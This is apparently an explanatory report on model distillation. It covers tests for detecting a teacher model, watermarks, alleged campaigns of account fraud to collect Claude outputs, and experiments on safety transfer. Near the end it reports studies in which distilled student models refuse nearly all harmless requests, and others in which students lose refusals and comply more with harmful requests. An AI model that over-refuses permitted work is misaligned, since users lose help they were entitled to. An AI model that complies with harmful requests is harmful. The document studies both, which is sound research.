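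Rawat and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which reports distillation only if the margin is significantly above the threshold on two separate question sets and both point to the same teacher. With thresholds set from the other R1 students, the rule detected distillation in six of the seven public models, and it never named another model as the teacher when R1 was left off the candidate list. But when the researchers set the threshold without any students of the true teacher, the rule named a wrong teacher in 5 of 19 controlled cases. Investigators who suspect distillation from a closed model rarely have confirmed students to calibrate on, so this second result may be closer to what they should expect.

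### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

The researchers then applied the method to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer.

The clearest result is for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. Its preview version, released in November 2024, is a good earlier checkpoint. R1 came out between the two, in January 2025, and ranked first on both question sets by a wide margin. Alibaba may therefore have trained the final version on R1's outputs.

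For R1 itself, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The earlier checkpoint here was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller model that doesn't reason at length. A model that has learned to reason will predict almost any reasoning text better than one that hasn't, regardless of its teacher, so the ranking may partly reflect that general change.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have no suitable predecessor, so Rawat and colleagues instead used GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest as possible teachers. But OpenAI could also have trained GPT-OSS on its own o1 model. If R1 and QwQ had learned from o1 too, all three would resemble one another even if OpenAI had used neither R1 nor QwQ. The researchers consider this case highly uncertain.

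A second test gives some support to a link between R1 and o1. O1 uses unusually many characters outside the basic English set, so Rawat and colleagues compared how well a model predicts o1's text with those characters intact and with each one spelled out as a code. After subtracting the earlier checkpoint's losses, the gap was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students they had trained on o1, and at most 0.037 for models they didn't expect to have learned from o1. R1's gap was 0.94, more than ten times that of the known students. This is not necessarily stronger evidence, because the value is far outside the range the researchers calibrated and the poor match between R1 and its earlier checkpoint may account for some of it. GPT-OSS-120B's gap fell from 0.83 to 0.32 when they replaced GPT-2 XL with the smaller GPT-OSS model as the baseline.

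Rawat and colleagues call all three results a "preliminary exploration rather than evidence sufficient to support definitive conclusions". They validated the method on students that had one teacher and were trained by supervised fine-tuning in the last stage. Real models may have several teachers at different stages, and those teachers may have learned from each other. Nobody yet knows which model the method would identify if one writes the training data and another rewrites it.

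One of the paper's six authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has accused DeepSeek of distilling American models. That is a reason to want an independent replication of the R1 result in particular. The researchers have published their code, which makes replication easier.

They describe the method as needing only black-box access, which usually means seeing a model's text and nothing else. However, it needs the probabilities that the suspect and its earlier checkpoint assign to text the tester supplies. Anyone can get these from open-weight models, but companies that sell closed models often don't provide them. The candidate teachers can be closed, because the tester only needs their text.

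Kimi K3.1 Pro would be convenient to test for a teacher because both it and K3 are open-weight. But comparing them could only detect a teacher that Moonshot used after K3, so it couldn't settle the dispute about K3 itself.

### Training models to show what innocence looks like

A threshold is hard to set because testers don't know how a model that wasn't distilled from the teacher would score. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, address this by training their own "shadow models", some distilled from the teacher and some not.

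Chen and Du took 500 questions and Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning on each, then fine-tuned 100 copies of a small Llama model. Fifty "distilled" copies learned to reproduce Qwen's reasoning, and fifty "independent" copies learned from reference answers produced without Qwen. Each copy was trained on a random half of the questions. They then measured how well each copy predicted Qwen's reasoning. For each question, they calculated whether the suspect model's result looked more like those of the distilled copies or the independent ones, and they added up this evidence over all 500.

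Suppose $M$ is the number of independent shadow models and $k$ is the number that match the teacher at least as closely as the suspect does. The p-value, roughly the chance that an innocent model would look this guilty, is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{M + 1}$$

If none of the 50 independent copies matches Qwen as closely as the suspect does, the p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, the lowest possible with 50 copies. If two of them do, it is 3/51, or about 6%. Reaching 0.1% would take 999 copies.

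The test flagged every distilled suspect model and cleared every independent one. Single questions were almost useless because the two groups' scores overlapped heavily, but the scores summed over 500 questions didn't overlap at all. The result also held in a smaller check with a Qwen student.

The study is short, its main test used one teacher and one student family, and the conditions favoured the method. The suspects had the same base model and training procedure as the shadow models, and the tester had questions from the suspect's own training data. A provider could only get those questions from its logs, and would first have to use account and network data to work out which customers were collecting answers for the suspect's developer. The shadow models would also have to be copies of the suspect's base model, which would be very expensive for a model the size of K3.1 Pro.

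The models in this experiment that were not distilled from Qwen are also easier to rule out than many real ones would be, because they learned from reference answers rather than another model's reasoning. A real model might have learned to reason from a different teacher or through reinforcement learning, and either could make it better at predicting Qwen's reasoning. Testing shadow models trained on other teachers' outputs would show how often the test identifies the wrong teacher.

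### Marks that pass from teacher to student

A provider can also prepare in advance by marking its model's text. A watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that readers can't see but someone with a secret key can detect. In one common design, the key and the last few tokens determine a random-looking number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 for every possible next token $v$. The model then writes the token with the highest value of

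$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose it gives "so" 60% and "but" 40%, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.7. The values are $0.5^{1/0.6} \approx 0.32$ and $0.7^{1/0.4} \approx 0.41$, so the model writes "but". Averaged over all possible keys, it would still write "so" 60% of the time, so the watermark doesn't favour any word overall. But the tokens it writes tend to have high numbers, and the owner can check for that by recalculating them with the key.

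A student that learns from marked text also picks up some of this preference. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TextSeal* with a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill teacher and a small Qwen student. All three watermarks they tested passed to the students, including SynthID, which they say Google uses in Gemini. With their own watermark, the odds of an unmarked student producing such a strong signal were far below one in a trillion. The students trained on marked text did about as well on grade-school mathematics as one trained on unmarked text from the same teacher.

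That test requires the exact training traces and the student's prediction at every position in them. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) developed a test that needs nothing from the suspect model except text. They calculate how training on that text would change a small model of their own, then do the same for the teacher's text under the real watermark key and under 999 decoy keys. After removing the changes that text from unrelated models also causes, they rank the keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's. If the real key ranks first, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The decoy keys serve the same purpose as Chen and Du's innocent models, but the tester doesn't have to train a new model for each key.

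At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of 1,200 distilled students when the watermark's random numbers depended on one previous token, and 45% when they depended on three. An older text-only test detected 29% and about 1% in the same two settings.

A negative result doesn't rule out a teacher, though. The newer test did no better than chance when a tenth or less of the student's training traces carried the watermark. It also works mainly on the subject the student learned from the teacher. It usually missed students distilled on mathematics when Chang and colleagues tested them on code or chat.

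The watermarks in these experiments leave the teacher's word probabilities unchanged on average. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a mark that students learn more readily, with some loss of quality. A secret key divides the possible next tokens into "green" and "red" halves, differently in each context. The method uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate which tokens would most increase a student's use of green tokens after training, and makes the teacher more likely to choose them.

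To test a suspect, the owner measures its average probability of choosing a green token over $n$ contexts, or the share of green tokens in its text if the suspect is closed. An unmarked model should come out at about one half. If the observed share is $g$, a cautious p-value is

$$p = e^{-2n(g - 0.5)^2}$$

A share of 51.5% over 1,000 contexts gives a p-value of 0.64, which is no evidence, but the same share over 10,000 contexts gives 0.01. On grade-school mathematics, Xu and colleagues' fingerprint reached a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary green-and-red watermark at the same teacher accuracy. The fingerprint also gets weaker as the share of marked training data falls. Because marking lowers the quality of the answers, a provider might mark only the answers to customers it already suspects.

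Some providers now watermark their text routinely. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic marks the text of Claude models launched after 2 August 2026, to comply with European transparency rules, and is adding the marks to older models too. Moonshot released K3 in July, so these watermarks can't show whether it was trained on Claude's text. In later models, a match could show training on Claude's text but not who collected it, because Anthropic says the watermark can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat. Developers will also collect some marked text by accident as it spreads across the web, and a sensitive test might eventually detect that.

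### Tests for borrowed weights

Kuditipudi and colleagues' method detects whether a developer built a model from another developer's weights, for example by fine-tuning an open-weight model without saying so. It doesn't detect training on another model's outputs.

Language models retain recent training data slightly better than older data. Developers usually shuffle their data, so an unrelated model's probabilities should not correlate with the order of the examples. If a model assigns higher probabilities to examples that came later in another model's training run, it is very likely derived from that other model.

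The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. For a correlation of $\rho$ over $n$ examples, the test statistic is roughly $\rho\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 examples, a correlation of 0.01 gives a statistic of 1, which would often occur by chance. A million examples would raise the statistic to 10, which is very unlikely to be chance.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. Their test also revealed an error in the documentation of one Pythia model, which was apparently trained on a different version of the dataset from the one its developers listed.

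A test like this could confirm that the weights of one of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen models came from Alibaba. It would not detect R1, which supplied only training text.

### Who can run each test

| Test | What the tester needs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an earlier checkpoint (Rawat and colleagues) | Token probabilities from the suspect and its earlier version, and the teacher's text, preferably with full reasoning | Any outsider, if both versions are open-weight |
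| Shadow models (Chen and Du) | Questions the suspect trained on, the teacher's reasoning, and many training runs | The teacher's owner, or an auditor with its logs |
| Watermark, checked on the training traces (Sander and colleagues) | The secret key, the traces, and the suspect's predictions | The teacher's owner, for an open-weight suspect |
| Watermark or fingerprint, checked on the suspect's text (Chang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues) | The secret key and many answers from the suspect | The teacher's owner, or an auditor it trusts with the key, even for a closed suspect |
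| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The original model's training data in order, and token probabilities from the suspect or estimates of them | The original developer, or anyone if the data is public |

Most of these tests depend on something that only the accuser has. The public can't check a watermark claim without the key, and a company accusing a competitor has an interest in the result. An independent auditor could hold the key and run the test against decoys, which would make the claim much more credible. Of these tests, only Rawat and colleagues' method lets an outsider look for a teacher without help from the teacher's owner, and it has the least reliable threshold.

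### Contact with a teacher and ability from a teacher

Even a correct positive result is very weak evidence of how much the student learned. Rawat and colleagues tested copies of a small Qwen model saved during training and could identify its teacher after only 32 training examples. They also identified the teacher of students that had barely improved. After training on Llama's answers, one Qwen student rose from 67.3% to 68.7% on grade-school mathematics and from 32.6% to 34.0% on a harder set, and the test still identified Llama as the teacher with very high confidence.

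In a more extreme case from Chang and colleagues' experiments, a group of students based on Google's Gemma 2 scored only about 11% on grade-school mathematics after distillation. The older text-only test still detected 88% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Chang and colleagues' own test mostly missed students that had failed to learn the task, so a positive result from it is better evidence that the student learned something, at least in mathematics, though it doesn't estimate how much.

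A cheap model that matches a frontier one could therefore test positive whether its developer got most of its reasoning from the teacher or added a few thousand of the teacher's answers to a model that could already reason. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to train the same model again without the teacher's text and compare the two versions on held-out tasks. Usually only the developer has the data to do that.

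## What providers' logs and developers' own accounts show

A company that sells access to a model keeps logs of the requests it receives. These logs can provide more direct evidence that a rival collected the model's answers than any test of the rival's finished model. But outsiders can't inspect the logs, and the provider usually competes with the company it accuses.

### What American companies and agencies allege

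OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In a more specific disclosure, quoted by the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google published its own report on such attempts in early 2026. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that April that Anthropic's account was the most detailed of the three companies' accounts, and that all three considered the activity a breach of their terms of service.

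In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by those three companies and four others.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count | Rough daily average |
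|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | | |
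| SenseTime | none | no count | | |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months. DeepSeek's September total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic reported an earlier figure of 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba. That figure covers 22 April to 5 June, so it overlaps with the 151 million.

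Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* points out that cheaper rivals could undercut Anthropic as it prepares to go public. The June letter also asked Congress to penalise the companies responsible.

Three US security agencies made similar accusations on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's second report. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes a joint advisory that lists which American models each company targeted. All six companies except StepFun are in the table. The advisory may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares technical evidence with the authorities.

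The agencies also object that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of data it got through distillation. But DeepSeek never presented that figure as the full cost of developing the model, and said when it published the figure that earlier research and experiments were not included.

### How Anthropic works out who is behind an account

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies that want access go through resellers, and the name on an account reveals little about who is using it. In February, Anthropic said it had matched accounts to companies through internet addresses, technical infrastructure and request metadata (details such as a request's timing). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

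Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. It identified MiniMax from metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the MiniMax traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

If the match to named researchers is accurate, it is strong evidence of who sent the requests. The quick switch to a new model is weaker evidence, because many ordinary customers also switch when a better model comes out.

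Resellers also make the counts less certain. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it links to Alibaba had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well. It had to divide up the traffic from shared accounts to count each company's exchanges, but it didn't publish its method or a margin of error.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic released no logs or account records for the distillation campaigns. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American think tank SCSP, relies on Anthropic's earlier figures but warns that they are allegations and have not been independently verified.

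An auditor could examine the records in confidence. Anthropic could also use Rawat and colleagues' method to compare the accused companies' open-weight models with their earlier versions. That method tends to fail when the tester can't see the teacher's reasoning, but Anthropic can see Claude's. Neither of Anthropic's disclosures included such a test.

### From collected answers to a trained model

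Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three generations of its models, Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Logs record what a company asked for but not what it did with the answers, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it linked the transcripts to those models.

In other cases, Anthropic may have seen some of the training work. It says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, and Z.ai used Claude to score and filter training data. Requests like these would contain the developer's own code or data, which is better evidence of training than a large number of answers.

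Anthropic also draws two broader conclusions. The first, from February, is that its rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It published no data to support this, such as a comparison of a model trained with and without text generated by Claude.

In September, Anthropic added that distillation had produced significant gains in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. It gave no scores, model sizes or numbers of exchanges. Even with those details, the research would show how much a developer could gain from Claude's text, not how much Alibaba or Moonshot actually gained. A model that already reasons well has less to gain than a weak one.

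The second conclusion is that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to models distilled from it. In February, Anthropic called distilled models "unlikely to retain" them, and in September it said the safeguards "do not transfer". It published no test results with either statement. The claim is clearly true of system-level safeguards such as classifiers, but finding out whether a student model learns to refuse dangerous requests takes controlled experiments.

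Anthropic also says that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible if the model has learned to reason better in general, but Anthropic published no data to support this claim either.

### What the accused companies say

The companies have said very little in public. NDTV Profit reported that Moonshot declined to comment on the September report and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond to requests made outside business hours. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). In September, neither Alibaba nor Z.ai immediately answered the Associated Press about the US agencies' advisory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at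 US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Their silence is weak evidence either way, since a company facing possible sanctions has good reason to let its government reply.

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless, defended distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Calling the accusations groundless disputes the facts, while the defense of distillation would apply even if the Chinese companies had distilled American models. Neither argument addresses the specific evidence about fraudulent accounts.

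The American company Thinking Machines used text from a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot releases Kimi K2.5 openly, so Thinking Machines had a legal way to use it. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's terms for R1 also allow other developers to distil it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

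In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, with supplementary material on the base model's training data. DeepSeek says there that it pre-trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

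The paper therefore accepts that R1 may have inherited something by accident, but denies deliberate copying. Peer reviewers don't normally inspect training data, so their approval can't settle the matter. R1's method could plausibly work without a teacher model, since reinforcement learning greatly improved a Qwen base model's mathematics without any teacher's text in an experiment by Huan and colleagues. However, that base model's pre-training data may have included other models' text. The R1 paper also can't address allegations about exchanges in 2026.

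DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish their models' architectures, which a company can't copy from the answers of a rival's model. A new architecture is good evidence that a company has capable engineers, but the company can still train on text from a rival's model. Companies can also adopt published ideas without distilling anything. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers copying others' innovations as one way for laboratories with less computing power to keep up.

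### How much of the progress does distillation explain?

The US agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. CyberScoop, which quotes the passage, reports that they cite the scale of the campaigns as a sign of distillation's importance.

The White House had made a more modest claim in April. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, wrote that distillation could let foreign companies sell much cheaper products that seem to match American ones "on select benchmarks", ASIS International reports. If the products only seem to match, their developers have gained less than the later advisory implies.

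Even analysts who want to punish the companies are cautious about how much distillation helps. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman support sanctions and warn that distillation makes Chinese laboratories look more independent than they are. But they call the amount of capability transferred "unclear and disputed" and say the companies make genuine advances of their own. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, where Bearman works, cites clear evidence of attempts to distil American models. That evidence can justify a policy response, but it doesn't show how well the attempts worked.

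SCSP says benchmark scores can't separate a company's own progress from gains due to distillation. Its timeline gives some reason to doubt that distillation was the main reason Chinese models caught up. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the distillation campaigns from late 2024, so most of the narrowing happened before them, and the gap widened while they were going on. The campaigns may still have had an effect, because the gap might have grown more without them. Some distillation may also have gone undetected before late 2024. SCSP's figures are visual estimates from a chart.

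Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, thinks people overstate the effect of distillation. Responding to Anthropic's February announcement in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible impact. If an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the 16.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax come to roughly 160 to 410 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Lambert concludes that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges could meaningfully improve post-training, but he wouldn't call them crucial.

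The September figures weaken the argument based on small volumes. DeepSeek's alleged 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about 80 times its February total. If Lambert's assumption about length holds, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, although some of those would come from the requests rather than Claude's answers.

Lambert's stronger argument is about how developers use the text. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that a teacher's reasoning is most useful early in post-training, when a developer wants to introduce a student model to a new subject. The developer then has to produce and filter more examples and put the student through extensive reinforcement learning. At that stage, the student has to generate its own attempts, which uses most of the compute. Lambert expects distillation to matter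 less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

He also points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that a teacher's outputs can unexpectedly make a student worse. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes text from frontier models as an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese laboratories' progress.

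However, early training on a teacher's examples can affect all the learning that follows. In the kind of reinforcement learning Kim and colleagues describe, a model learns from a problem only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. Suppose a student model fails every attempt at a type of physics problem. A few thousand worked examples from a teacher might raise its success rate to 5%, which would give reinforcement learning some successes to reward. The student would then make most of its remaining progress through its own attempts, but it might have made none without the examples.

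Companies can also use another model during reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, and Z.ai had it write tasks, solutions and tests. Lambert doubts that this made much difference, because the reported samples were few and grading by a model is unreliable. His first reason relies on earlier, smaller sample counts for DeepSeek, so the second is now the stronger one.

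The benefit probably also varies between companies, so a single estimate for "Chinese models" would hide differences. Lambert sees access to American models as a substitute for scarce chips, because a company can collect answers from them instead of generating them on its own chips. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* argues that losing this access would hurt independent laboratories most, but would be only a temporary setback even for them. Large technology companies have more data of their own.

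Release dates can rule out some specific claims. According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have influenced K3. According to the September report, Moonshot's requests went mainly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. Moonshot could therefore have trained K3 on Claude's text even if the accusation about Fable is wrong. DeepSeek V4 was already available for testing in April, so DeepSeek's exchanges from July can't explain V4's scores.

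### Why a count of exchanges is not a share of capability

Many exchanges never become training examples. Anthropic says most of Z.ai's requests over ten days in June were for cleaning up text Z.ai had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and study new architectures. Anthropic doesn't break its totals down by purpose. An agent that calls Claude 100 times while fixing a bug generates 100 exchanges but only one complete example of how to fix it.

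Lambert says that fine-tuning datasets have typically contained on the order of a million prompts. If Alibaba's are a similar size, most of its 151 million exchanges must have been discarded, combined into longer examples or used for something else.

Training examples also differ greatly in value. Muennighoff and colleagues found that 1,000 carefully chosen examples improved a student model's mathematics score almost as much as all 59,000 they had collected. A company could therefore gain much more from a few thousand well-chosen exchanges than from millions that teach its model what it already knows. The low volume of DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges doesn't show that they contributed little, although DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model of its own when Anthropic made the allegation.

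Even perfect records of the training data wouldn't give a single percentage for how much of its capabilities a model inherited, because the effects of different kinds of training overlap. Let $s$ be a model's score on a held-out test, $D$ the developer's own post-training and $T$ the teacher's text. Here are some made-up scores.

| Training after the base model | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither, $s(\varnothing)$ | 40 |
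| Teacher's text only, $s(T)$ | 55 |
| Developer's own post-training only, $s(D)$ | 60 |
| Both, $s(D,T)$ | 65 |

The two together add 25 points. The teacher's contribution depends on whether it is measured before or after the developer's own work:

$$s(T) - s(\varnothing) = 15 \qquad\qquad s(D,T) - s(D) = 5$$

The teacher accounts for 60% of the gain in the first calculation and 20% in the second. Averaging the two gives 40%, but averaging is only a convention. The 5-point figure is more useful for predicting what would happen if the company lost access to the teacher, because the company would still have its own training methods.

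Even the 5 points may overstate how much the company depends on Claude as a teacher. It could instead use an open-weight model or an earlier model of its own. If that substitute added 4 points, the company would lose only 1 point without Claude.

### A comparison that could measure the effect

To measure the effect directly, a developer would train three copies of the same base model with otherwise the same recipe. The first would train on the teacher's text, the second on an equal amount of text from a permitted source, such as an open-weight model, and the third on neither. The developer would have to repeat the reinforcement learning for each copy, because what a model learns at that stage can depend on its earlier training. It would then test all three on held-out tasks, ideally training each version several times to see how much the scores vary by chance.

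If only the third copy did badly, training the model required a teacher, but not that particular one. If the first copy beat both others, the original teacher contributed something the substitute couldn't. If all three scored the same, the text added nothing beyond the developer's own training, at least on those tests.

This would be very expensive for a model as large as K3, and only Moonshot has the data and the training recipe. Anthropic could run a smaller version because it has records of both the requests and Claude's answers. It could fine-tune an open-weight base model on a sample of these records, fine-tune a second copy on an open-weight teacher's answers to the same requests, and publish both scores. That would give the first public estimate of how much the collected text helps at the fine-tuning stage, though the advantage might shrink or grow during reinforcement learning.

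## Experiments on whether safety passes from teacher to student

A student model can learn to refuse dangerous requests the same way it learns to solve equations, by training on text in which the teacher does it. That text can include the teacher's refusals and its reasoning about why one chemistry question is harmless and another isn't. Anthropic's statement that its safeguards do not transfer to distilled models therefore needs testing, at least for the safety behaviour that comes from a model's weights.

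Safety can get lost in several ways. The training data may contain few or no refusals. Training on harmless data can weaken refusals that the student had already learned. A student may learn the wording of a refusal without learning which requests call for one. The student also doesn't inherit system-level safeguards, which stay with the teacher's provider.

The student's safety also depends on the model it starts from. A base model has no safety training to lose, and it will refuse only what it learns to refuse from the distillation data or later safety training. If the student starts from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, distillation can make it more or less safe. Most experiments start from chat models and measure harmful compliance, the share of harmful test requests that get an unsafe answer, usually as judged by another model.

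### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small chat models on about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Each student learned partly from reference answers and partly from the token probabilities of a larger model in the same family.

The researchers also varied the chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. They trained some students with the template and others on the same text without it, then ran the safety tests on all of them with the template, as in normal use. The table shows harmful compliance on two of the four tests.

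| Student | Test | Before distillation | Distilled without template | Distilled with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

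Every student complied with harmful requests more often after distillation with the template, although the training data contained nothing harmful. A plausible reason is that the students had learned to refuse in chat format, so new training in that format overwrites the refusals more directly. The researchers' measurements of internal activity fit this explanation, since training with the template moved the models' refusal direction further and left it worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

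Gemma's average score on ordinary instructions rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the template, but only to 23.6 without it. A developer who wants a useful model therefore has a reason to use the template, even though it does more damage to safety.

Much of the damage occurred even without a teacher. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the reference answers alone, its harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2%, slightly more than with distillation. But for Llama on HarmBench, distillation did more damage than ordinary fine-tuning (39.8% against 22.5%).

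The researchers conclude that the student's template matters most, but in their results the combination of the teacher's and student's formats appears to matter more. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% with the template only on the student's side, 16.9% with it only on the teacher's side, and 51.4% with it on both. Llama's rate on HarmBench was also much lower when the two sides used different formats (11.4% and 13.4%) than when neither used the template (29.8%). Perhaps a teacher that reads a different format gives the student a less consistent signal, but the experiment doesn't test this.

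### Answers from a safer teacher

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training a student on a safe teacher's answers to harmful requests can make the student less safe (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*). They collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three chat models on them. They had access only to o1-mini's text, as a company distilling a rival's closed model would.

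They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, on which o1-mini's own harmful compliance was 3.1%. The last column shows results from a second round of training, described after the table.

| Student | Before | Trained on all of o1-mini's answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

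Llama's rise in the middle column could easily be chance, but the other two rises held up when the researchers repeated the training.

A judging model classed 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. A student may learn from boundary answers to engage with such subjects without learning where o1-mini would have stopped. When Zhang and colleagues trained new students on the simple refusals alone, Qwen and Llama ended up safer than they had started. Gemma still became less safe, though by less.

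This is evidence that refusals can pass from a closed model to a student with a different base through text alone. It is weaker evidence that boundary answers caused the earlier damage, because removing them also shrank the training set. Training a student on a random sample of the same size would show how much the smaller set mattered. Simple refusals are so alike that repeating one stock sentence thousands of times might have had the same effect, so the students may have learned to refuse more often without learning any of o1-mini's judgement.

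The researchers measured only unsafe answers and grade-school mathematics, so their results don't show whether the students also began to refuse harmless requests. The mathematics scores fell in both rounds. After training on simple refusals, Llama solved 61% of the problems, down from 70%.

Part of Qwen's rise in harmful compliance is less worrying, because a model that writes a language badly can look safe and then look less safe as it improves. Before distillation, Qwen gave unusable answers to 87% of the Swahili prompts, which the test doesn't count as unsafe. Afterwards it wrote more coherent Swahili, and more of what it wrote was harmful. Its overall rate of harmful compliance rose by 6.1 points in the languages with the least training text available, but by only 1.7 points in those with the most.

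### Refusing nearly everything

A student can also learn to refuse harmless requests far more often than its teacher does. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) used on-policy distillation with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. In a set of 6,000 prompts, half of them harmful, the teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. One version of the method made a smaller Qwen student refuse nearly all the harmless requests.

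That version compares the student and teacher over complete answers. Refusals are short and formulaic, so once an answer begins with an apology, the two models' predictions for the rest are almost the same. A helpful answer can continue in many ways, so their predictions can differ much more. The student can therefore reduce its total difference from the teacher by refusing.

Strauss and colleagues show that, at each step, this training works as if the teacher had different preferences from its real ones. If $\pi_T(v)$ is the teacher's probability for the next token $v$, and $D(v)$ is the expected disagreement over the rest of the answer after $v$, the student is pushed towards

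$$\bar\pi_T(v) \propto \pi_T(v)\, e^{-D(v)}$$

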